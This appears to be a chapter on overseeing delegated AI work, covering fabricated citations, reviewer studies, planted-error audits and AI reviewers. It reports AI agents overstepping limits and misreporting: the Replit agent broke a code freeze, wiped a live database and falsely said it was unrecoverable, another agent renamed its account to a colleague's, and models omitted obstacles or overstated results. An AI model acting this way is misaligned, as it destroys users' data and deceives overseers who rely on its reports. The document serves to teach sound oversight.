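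In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline and filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge. The lawyer had already asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, he and a colleague filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

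Looking up the case in one of those databases would have taken a few minutes. The lawyer instead checked it by asking the system that had produced the error.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI. It held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025, many involving people who represented themselves. Courts are probably better than most places at exposing such errors, because each side pays someone to look for faults in the other's filings and the judge's staff also look up the cited cases.

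### How common false sources are

Like the entries in the AI Incident Database, these publicised cases are weak evidence of how often delegated work fails, especially because GPTZero used an automated search to pick out suspicious reports.

Raconteur describes a study in *The Lancet* which found that 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers, or about one in 176, contained fabricated references by early 2026, twelve times the 2023 figure. Another study estimated that 2% of all citations on the Social Science Research Network, a website where researchers post papers, were fabricated. This rate is much higher than it looks because it counts citations, not papers. If a typical paper there has 50 citations, there would be an average of one fabricated citation per paper, though a minority of very bad papers could account for most of them.

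### Agents that damage live systems

A false reference does no harm until somebody relies on it. An agent with access to a company's systems can do harm immediately.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit and posting about it daily on social media. The application's live database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing without his permission.

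By Lemkin's account and the agent's own log, the deletion went roughly like this:

1. The agent looked something up in the database and got an empty result.
2. It treated the empty result as a fault that it should repair.
3. Without asking, it ran a command that altered the structure of the database, and this wiped the live records.
4. When Lemkin asked what had happened, it admitted breaking the freeze and told him that he could not restore the data.
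5. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin also said that the agent had earlier covered up faults in the program with made-up data and false test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating the development database from the live one, and worked on a mode for planning changes with the agent without letting it edit the code.

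Earlier checks were unlikely to predict this. Lemkin had watched the agent build working software for more than a week, which was good evidence that it could do so, but not of what it would do after an unexpected empty result. The freeze was also only a sentence in a conversation, and nothing in the system prevented the agent from running the command.

The effective check here is to list what the agent can change before the work starts, and to remove any access the job doesn't require. An agent that builds an application can work on a copy of the data. If it must work on live records, the system can require a person to approve any command that deletes them. The organisation should also practise restoring a backup. Lemkin recovered the data because he tried the restore function despite what the agent had told him about it.

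Some harmful actions are much less visible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", which nobody ever changed back. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

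Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the account renaming and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its own workspace. Few managers would read a log of all 98 actions, but they could easily read a list of those two. An organisation can have its systems automatically list every change to shared files, accounts and databases, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention them. Giving the agent a chat account without administrator rights would have prevented the renaming.

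### Reports that leave out what went wrong

When an agent finishes a long job, it usually writes a short account of what it did. That account is often all a busy manager reads.

When OpenAI released two models in November 2026, it tested how complete these accounts are. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Other organisations can easily do the same by telling an agent to list everything it skipped, assumed or could not open. An empty list still doesn't prove that nothing was skipped, because the instructions don't prevent every omission.

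Agents can also exaggerate in their accounts of their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch knew this because it could compare their methods with the human one. A company that asks an agent for something new often has no such comparison and has only the agent's write-up to rely on.

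A multi-agent system can return a final answer that none of its agents produced. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by one such system. In 26 of them, the AI supplier's content filter had blocked a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that had not come from any agent. Someone who saw only the answer could not have known that the work had stopped.

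Even an agent trained never to mislead anyone could not fully verify its own work, because it writes its report from the same information it used to do the job. If it misread a date, it will report the wrong date, and if it never noticed a folder, it can't list that folder as something it left out. Asking it to check again helps only if it goes back to the files, and agents sometimes describe checks they never made. Wang and colleagues found one that described the distances it was checking as "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

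An omission can also lead the reviewer to check the wrong thing. Suppose an agent at the insurer is asked to summarise a month's 3,000 claims, cannot open 60 scanned files, and reports that it has summarised the month's claims. A reviewer could read all 2,940 summaries without finding the problem, because the missing ones aren't among them. Comparing the number of files with the number of summaries would reveal it in a minute. In programming, the equivalent is to rerun the tests on a clean machine instead of relying on the agent's statement that they passed. In both cases the reviewer gets the evidence from somewhere other than the agent.

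### Errors that spread through a long task

An early mistake is especially harmful when later work depends on it. Suppose an agent handling a claim misreads the date of an accident and writes the wrong date in its notes. It then looks up the policy for the wrong year, concludes that the customer had no cover, drafts a refusal and passes the case to a second agent, which checks that the letter matches the notes. The letter passes this check, and every step after the first is reasonable given the wrong date.

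Wang and colleagues tried to trace such errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most began as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 74 runs, the agents reused the error later. The visible failure typically came two-thirds of a run after the original mistake, and a misread document often took longer to cause one than an invented fact did. In some runs, a managing agent garbled the task before its team had properly started work, so the team could do its work correctly and still solve the wrong problem.

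In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response removed the error completely. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so they soon ran into the same problem again.

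These results suggest which checks are worth building. For each run, the study recorded every type of check that would have been able to detect the error and reach it:

- In 70 runs, a separate reviewer could have caught it by reading the evidence that the agents had ignored.
- A written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, would have helped in 64 runs.
- In 41 runs, it would have been enough for the agent to compare its beliefs with the actual files or web pages before acting on them.
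- Rules for stopping an agent that loops or waits too long would have reached 38.
- Requiring a source for every stored fact would have reached 36, and was most often the most direct remedy.

The reviewer in the first of these has to read more than the finished work. In the example of the wrong accident date, a second agent that compared the letter with the notes would approve the letter. To catch the error, it would need to open the original claim form. The insurer could apply the rule about sources by having the agent record the file page it took each date and amount from, and having a person look up the two or three facts that decide the claim.

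Returning an agent to an earlier saved point would have been enough in only 35 runs, provided that somebody had known when the error first occurred. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

Nobody has tested these checks on the runs. An AI annotator judged from the logs which failures each check would have caught, and a reviewer who knows that a run failed will find the warning signs more easily than one watching it live. The study also covers only failures. Successful runs may contain just as many ignored contradictions that turned out to be harmless, and if so, stopping the work at every contradiction would waste a lot of time. The logs come from older systems working on questions and programming tasks in closed test environments, so today's agents may notice more contradictions. The insurer could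 easily check whether its own agents do by planting a wrong date in a few test claims and following how they handle it.

### Signs and checks

The signs in this table should prompt a closer look, but work that shows none of them can still be wrong. Someone should therefore also apply the checks to a random sample of work that looks fine.

| Failure | Visible sign | Effective check |
|---|---|---|
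| Invented source | A title that specialists don't recognise, or a paragraph number that the document doesn't have | Find the source independently of the AI system |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | A surprising figure, or a source older than the thing it supposedly describes | Read the relevant passage, or ask the organisation that the claim is about |
| Harmful action by an agent | Missing records, renamed accounts or messages that nobody expected | Remove unneeded permissions beforehand, require approval for deletions and list every change to shared systems |
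| Incomplete or exaggerated report | A long job with no reported problems, or totals that don't match | Count inputs and outputs, and rerun tests without the agent |
| Error that spreads | A fact repeated many times without a source, or an agent that keeps looping or waiting | Trace the deciding facts back to the original documents |

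## Getting reviewers to catch errors

Most of these checks need a reviewer, but adding one does not by itself remove errors. Suppose the insurer asks a clerk to approve each summary before anyone uses it. To stop a bad summary, the clerk has to open the right part of the claim file, notice that the summary leaves something out, and send it back. An approval looks the same whether the clerk checked the claim file or only read the summary.

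*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes the same problem in software. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change won't work. But when an AI-written change has already passed its automatic tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and may believe they do understand it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, visibly failed a check on others, and on the rest contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, or found evidence of it and misread it. The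 researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining a system's work at first, then handing tasks over without much thought once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Repeated good results may lead people to check less until something visibly goes wrong, though 12 interviews can't show how often this happens.

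### What people do with wrong answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who treat skin conditions 16 multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then received an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the guideline or textbook passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and made a final choice. The researchers did not tell them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

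Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians did better with CORA, and one did worse.

An average like this can hide how people treat bad advice, so the researchers calculated two further rates. When physicians were wrong at first and the AI system was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were right at first and the AI system was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (relative self-reliance). A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both, while someone who copied every AI answer would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

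Self-reliance depended heavily on whether physicians thought the citations supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They had reason to trust citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that supported the answer.

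The 8 in 23 comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53%. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading citations may have been harder. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question twice. CORA wrote its answers with Llama-4 Scout, an older model that the researchers chose because a clinic can run it on its own computers. A current model would probably give fewer wrong answers, but this study can't show whether physicians would be any better at rejecting them.

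The results look less encouraging when treated as physicians reviewing CORA's work, which is closer to delegation. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians who copied every answer would have been right more often than those who used their judgement. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. CORA may do worse in a clinic, because the researchers used only questions for which it had found enough relevant text. Still, anyone who adds a reviewer to an accurate system should count the correct answers the reviewer overturns as well as the errors they catch.

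In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both by planting errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, producing 26 valid planted errors. They told participants to verify the AI scores instead of copying them, but did not mention the planted errors.

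The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. These percentages are rough because the study is small and one researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI judge's comments.

If the insurer's reviewers did equally well, they would catch 26 of the 60 defective summaries each month and miss the other 34. They would also send back 294 good summaries, so only about one in 12 of the summaries they rejected would be defective. After a few weeks of this, they might well start to distrust their own suspicions.

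Dong and colleagues also found that experts rarely changed their own scores, even when they recognised that the AI score was bad. This was often the right response to a planted error, because they had already scored the video themselves. But in an office where an AI draft goes out unless somebody stops it, a reviewer who notices a mistake and does nothing lets it through.

Reviewers also leave out good recommendations. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. For two cases they could search the internet and reference works but not use AI, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. Their plans were modestly better when they could use AI. But they typically sent the chatbot only one or two messages per case, omitted many of its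 good recommendations, and scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the chatbot's answers to their messages.

The scoring rewarded complete plans, and a physician may leave out a routine follow-up because it seems too obvious to write down. So some of this apparent underreliance may be harmless.

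Wu and colleagues found that omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' own advice. Following that advice directly risked severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Reviewers can question a drug that appears in a plan, but to notice that an important blood test is missing, they have to think of the test themselves, just as the insurer's clerks would have had to suspect that there was a doctor's letter.

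### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Wolfe and co-authors established this in an experiment published in 2005. People missed the object they were looking for 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same pattern in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer, and among trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students.

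People may miss rare targets because they learn how long a search is usually worth and give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Their minds may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on rare and common targets and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

When a more accurate AI system makes errors rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them, but far fewer get through in total. A 7% miss rate on 1,000 images with 500 targets means 35 misses, while a 30% miss rate on 1,000 images with ten targets means three. However, the reviewer now finds seven targets instead of 465 in the same number of images. The organisation also can't assume that a reviewer who caught most of the errors in the pilot will catch the same share a year later, when there are fewer to find.

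Nobody seems to have tested this properly on generative output by varying how often AI-written work contains an error and counting how many errors people miss. Checking a summary takes minutes, while searching an image takes seconds, and the reviewer of a summary doesn't know what the error will look like. Both differences could matter. Lijo's experiment comes closest, but it used an AI reviewer, which skipped most of its checks because it was given a falsely low error rate. Hearing that errors are rare may also affect a reviewer differently from reading hundreds of clean summaries in a row. An organisation could test this on its own staff by planting errors at different rates in different months.

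*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to stop people from missing rare targets in visual search. These included making people wait before answering, splitting the image into two halves, and showing them which parts they had not yet looked at. None of these solved the problem, so telling a reviewer to slow down and be careful is unlikely to be enough.

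### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. They also have to look at the original material, which many people skip. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people used a chatbot that had false information planted in its answers. People who kept the false information out of their work tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let it in tended to skip that first reading and copy whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false answer.

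These habits are associated with better results, but the study doesn't show that imposing them would improve anyone's work. Careful people may both read the task first and catch more errors. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered before seeing CORA's answer, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. No group saw CORA's answer first, so this study can't show whether that would have been worse.

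The recorded answer is useful even if the reviewer later changes their mind, because it shows where the person and the AI system disagreed. In 171 of the 736 decisions, CORA was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, and in 48 the reverse was true. A third reader who settled those 219 cases correctly would have raised accuracy to 94%, well above what CORA or the physicians achieved. No real third reader is perfect, but sending disagreements to a colleague is probably better than asking one person to judge whether they or the machine made the mistake.

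A clerk who reads the whole claim file before opening the summary repeats the AI's work and saves no time. Liu and colleagues also note that techniques for making people think first add to their mental effort and can lead them to reject good advice. The insurer could therefore use this method for one claim in ten, or only for refusals. A less demanding version is for the clerk to list what the summary should mention for that type of claim before reading it. A clerk who has written "medical evidence?" is more likely to notice if the summary leaves out the doctor's letter, although nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

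### Attaching evidence that is quick to check

Making errors easier to find reduces both the effort of checking and the number of errors that escape, as the arithmetic of acceptable error rates showed. But evidence helps only if the reviewer uses it to test the claim. In the study of physicians, citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases where a citation seemed to support the answer and in 34% where none did.

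This happened under conditions that favoured careful checking. Chanda and colleagues highlighted the relevant sentences, hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that prestigious titles would not sway readers, and required readers to judge every passage. A busy reader who sees only a small numbered link will probably check less carefully. The researchers suggest testing designs that warn when the search for sources went badly, that distinguish sources that prove the answer from those that only cover the same subject, or that require an explicit check before anyone changes an answer.

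The insurer could build such a check fairly cheaply. When the system states "policy lapsed on 3 March", it could open the page of the file it used and ask the clerk to type in the date shown there, instead of only providing a link. This takes perhaps twenty seconds and requires the clerk to read the page. Doing it for every sentence would be tedious, so the insurer should save it for the two or three facts that decide the claim.

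Citations cannot reveal a document that the summary ignores. To find such omissions, the reviewer needs a list of everything in the file that marks each item the system could not read or did not use. An ordinary program should make the list, because an AI system that overlooked a document may also leave it off the list.

### Stopping the work at set points

On a long task, a person can also review the work at a few fixed points, before later steps depend on a mistake. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on AI agents that did social science research, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In one version, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own code to prepare the data and calculate the results. In the other, fixed programs did the data work and calculations, and a person had to approve the research question, the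 method for establishing cause and effect, and finally the paper.

Both versions used the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three experts who did not know which version they were judging found a critical failure in 72 of the 100 uninterrupted runs and 16 of the 100 controlled ones. Invented references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 uninterrupted runs and 3 controlled ones.

Human approval deserves only part of the credit. In another 80 runs, the researchers switched the approvals and the fixed programs on and off separately:

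| | Person approves at three points | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 4 of 20 runs failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| AI agents write the code | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

In the column totals, approvals cut failures from 21 in 40 runs to 13 in 40. In the row totals, the fixed programs cut them from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40. Both seem to help, but with only 20 runs in each cell, comparisons between individual cells are unreliable, and the three fewer failures in the top row could easily be chance. An organisation that can replace part of an agent's work with an ordinary, well-tested program should probably do that before adding another approval.

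Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if a defective result went forward, so a run in which a person refused to approve a bad paper was not a failure. The low failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 84 of the 100 controlled runs produced good research. The experts found the method unconvincing in 35 of them. In one run, the agents tried to measure how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A fixed statistical test showed that the groups they were comparing had already been diverging before the scheme began. Early drafts understated this problem, and the AI reviewers did not at first treat it as fatal, but the person at the final stopping point refused to approve the paper.

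That is a benefit, since an unpublished bad paper misleads nobody, but the organisation still has no paper. The study also did not record how long people spent at each stopping point, what they looked at, or whether another person would have decided differently. It therefore can't show how much time and effort the approvals took, or how well they would work if a hurried manager clicked through them.

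When an agent stops for review matters as well as how often. For an agent that handles insurance claims, the best early stop is probably just after it has listed the documents and the dates that decide the claim, because an error there spoils everything that follows and a clerk can check the list in a minute or two. The insurer might then require a person to approve any refusal before the letter goes out. If the agent asked for permission at every step, staff would soon approve its requests without reading them.

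### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A manager can't judge a reviewer by counting the errors they find, because a reviewer may find none either because the work is clean or because they weren't paying attention. If the manager plants a known number of errors in the work, they can directly measure the share that the reviewer catches.

Planting errors also gives an estimate of how many real errors escape. Suppose the insurer plants 100 errors in its summaries over several months. Its reviewers catch 45 of them and also find 27 real errors. If real errors are as hard to catch as planted ones, the 27 are about 45% of the total, so there were about 60 real errors and reviewers missed 33. With 100 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from 35 to 55%, which puts the number of real errors between about 49 and 77. If the insurer had planted only 20 errors and the reviewers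 had caught nine, the range for real errors would be about 40 to 117, which is too wide to be very useful.

Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the screens. Students found more of the rare Ts when the session included extra screens where a T was common or always present, followed by feedback on whether they had found it. False alarms remained very rare. The method added 50 screens for every 250 real ones, and students took about 8% longer to decide that a screen had no T. Earlier research using short bursts of frequent targets also reduced misses but, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, increased false alarms.

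The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for both Ts and Os, and they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A further experiment suggested that the method works by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. If the insurer plants misspelt names because they are easy to make, its reviewers will probably become good at finding misspelt names. It should instead plant summaries that leave out a scanned letter, since that is the error it most needs to catch.

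Airports already do something similar. Screening machines in many countries insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one, and the machine records each screener's results. Those whose monthly scores fall too low must take further training.

Whoever plants errors in live work must keep a list of them and correct every one before it affects a customer. Otherwise, a planted error may lead to somebody's claim being wrongly refused. Staff should also know that planted errors exist, though not where they are, because if they later discovered secret tests, the loss of goodwill could outweigh what the tests revealed about accuracy.

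### Adding a second reviewer

Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second reviewer helps catch the errors that one person misses. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not. In both screening and office work, a second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review.

How an organisation combines its reviewers' judgements can matter more than how many reviewers it has. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which several people labelled the same images. Pooling their answers generally reduced mistakes, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained the target, because individuals were already missing more than half of the targets. Majority voting makes a miss rate that high worse. If three reviewers each independently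 miss 55% of errors, the majority will miss about 57%. If the organisation investigates whenever any reviewer raises a concern, it will miss only 17%, but it will also have to investigate every false alarm.

Reviewers need to work separately, because someone who sees a colleague's approval first has a reason to look less carefully. It also helps to give them different jobs. If two clerks read only the summary of a file, both will miss a letter that the summary leaves out. If one reads the summary and the other goes through the list of documents, each may catch something the other can't.

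### Using AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap and don't get bored. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested eleven AI systems and configurations on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors in total. Some errors were altered statements and others were deletions, such as a missing explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93.

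All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, one paper was missing its statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged this. Omissions also cause most of the severe errors in AI medical advice, so AI reviewers are least dependable at catching the type of mistake that most needs to be caught in AI output.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the number of comments suggests why they matter. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, to find 71 planted errors. All eleven reviewers together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many probably overlap, and some must describe real faults in the original papers, but someone has to read them to find out. GPT-5.5's reviews cost about four cents per planted error caught, not including the much higher cost of paying someone to read the comments.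 An AI judge decided which comments matched the planted errors, with only some spot checks, so small differences between systems mean little.

Other studies measured both misses and false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors. If real mistakes are about as hard to find as planted ones, the 60 papers contained about 440 such mistakes, and the checker missed about 175.

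In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. The best caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false, though another panel of AI models did most of the judging. Comments on mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

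When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, it caught 28.8% of the errors. With the same model and nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how, it caught 61%. Given the short request, the agent read the paper and replied, but given the long instructions, it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers. With about 470 words of instructions, it caught 53.1% of the errors, but 16.7% of its comments were false, compared with 3.5% with the long instructions. If an organisation has tried an AI reviewer with a casual request and found it useless, the request may be the main reason.

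Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code didn't open the cited astrophysics papers, although it had access to them. It caught 26.7% of the citation errors. The same researchers' system, Skepthical, has to fetch the cited papers, and it caught 46.7%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned more of the literature, requiring this step brought no clear advantage. For an organisation's own claim files or contracts, which no model has seen in training, it is safer to make the reviewer open the source.

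False alarms become a bigger burden as errors get rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI tools that look for fabricated references. If about 2% of references are fabricated, one in every six to ten warnings from the best tools is correct. For the most aggressive tools, it is fewer than one in 35, even though they catch at least 87% of the fabrications. This many false alarms is tolerable when a person can dismiss each one in a minute by looking up a title, but would be impractical if each took an hour in an archive. The tools also did much worse on references from after their models' training ended, so a checker that works well on older references may reject real new ones.

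### When reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 of 100 errors. If they miss errors independently, the second will catch 60% of the 40 that the first missed, and together they will catch 84. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they will still catch only 60, and the second review will just make people more confident in the work.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, then the share that both miss is

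m² + r × m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses tell you nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss the same errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six AI reviewers or groups of reviewers on the astrophysics papers and found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54. For two reviewers who each catch 60%, this gives:

| Correlation between their misses | Errors caught by the pair, out of 100 | Added by the second reviewer |
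|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 79 | 19 |
| 0.54 | 71 | 11 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.54, the second reviewer costs as much as the first and finds fewer than a fifth as many new errors.

The more reviewers there are, the further their combined results fall short of what independence would predict. If the eleven reviewers in Litvak's benchmark had missed errors independently, an average error would have had about one chance in 6,500 of escaping them all, so they should have caught all 100, but they missed seven. Several of the eleven were versions of the same model, and some errors are hard for everyone. Running the same model three times found nothing new after the first run, so an organisation shouldn't count repeated reviews by one model as separate opinions.

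Using models from different companies helps somewhat. Wu and colleagues had AI models revise medical advice, and those revising a different company's work improved it by 2.6 percentage points more, on average, than those revising their own. The quality of the model that did the final review mattered more. Reviewers that use very different methods can help further. When checking citations and numbers, Skepthical and Claude Code caught errors that overlapped hardly more than would be expected by chance, perhaps because one fetched the sources and the other wrote programs to check the arithmetic.

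A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of good work, and the organisation investigates everything either flags, it will investigate 19% of its good work. If it investigates only what both flag, that falls to 1%, but if each reviewer catches 60% of errors, only 36% of errors will be investigated.

For the insurer, the cheapest sensible arrangement is probably to have an AI reviewer compare every summary with its file, and a person read the full file for each summary it flags. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 60% of the 60 defective summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The person would have to read 330 files a month, which takes 110 hours at 20 minutes each, instead of 1,000 hours for all 3,000. They would find 36 defective summaries and miss the 24 among the 2,670 unflagged ones. If each escaped error takes ten hours to deal with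 and each repair takes ten minutes, catching those 36 would save about 354 hours.

The insurer would still need someone to read a random sample of the unflagged files. If the AI reviewer can't read scanned letters any better than the system that wrote the summaries, it will pass every summary that omits a scanned letter, and its reports won't show the problem. A sample of 300 unflagged files would take another 100 hours to read and contain, on average, only two or three of the 24 remaining defects, but if those all involve scanned letters, the insurer will know what to fix.

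## Deciding who is responsible, and giving them time and authority

A reviewer who discovers that the system leaves out scanned letters can send back the summaries in front of them, but usually can't pause the system, pay for a new test or tell the board that the saving will be smaller than expected. At the hypothetical insurer, one manager chose the system, tested it, set up the spot checks and reported the results, so nobody else had the job of checking whether she was right.

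Her job combined four roles, which need different things:

| Role | Information | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the task | The error rate, and who pays for escaped errors | A few hours a month to read actual output | To set the acceptable error rate, fund review and limit which cases the system handles |
| Validator of the system | A free choice of real cases, and notice of every change to the system | Days or weeks before launch, and again after changes | To refuse approval or attach conditions |
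| Reviewer of each output | The original material and a list of known weaknesses | A set number of minutes per item, free of other work | To send work back without missing a personal target |
| Person who can stop its use | Complaints, audit results and reviewers' warnings as they come in | Very little in a normal month, but somebody must always be reachable | To switch the system off immediately, with staff available to do the work another way |

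A small firm can't give these roles to four people, but some can be combined with little harm. An owner who also reviews output, for example, learns a lot about it. Having the owner also validate the system is riskier, because the owner usually gets the credit for the saving and so benefits from a pass. New York's technology office ran the city's chatbot and also calculated its accuracy, and outside auditors got a lower figure from the same system. A firm with ten employees could have someone from another department choose the test files and read them, which might take two days.

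Of everything in the table, organisations probably neglect the power to stop the system most. The insurer's system saves about 500 hours of reading a month. If the insurer has already let go the clerks who did that reading, whoever has the authority to switch the system off will hesitate, because claims will pile up.

Time is easier to check than authority, because a manager can add it up. The insurer's staff would need 210 hours a month, more than one full-time job, to read the 330 summaries that an AI reviewer flags and a random 300 that it doesn't. If the insurer assigns this work to a clerk who already has a full caseload, the clerk won't have time to do it.

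### Amazon's outages in March 2026

On 2 March 2026 Amazon's shopping site began showing customers the wrong delivery times at checkout. According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised, this caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. In a worse outage on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. According to the documents, this outage led to 6.3 million lost orders and was caused by a change that had gone live without Amazon's formal documentation and approval process.

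Amazon discussed the outages at its weekly retail technology meeting on 10 March. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wanted senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

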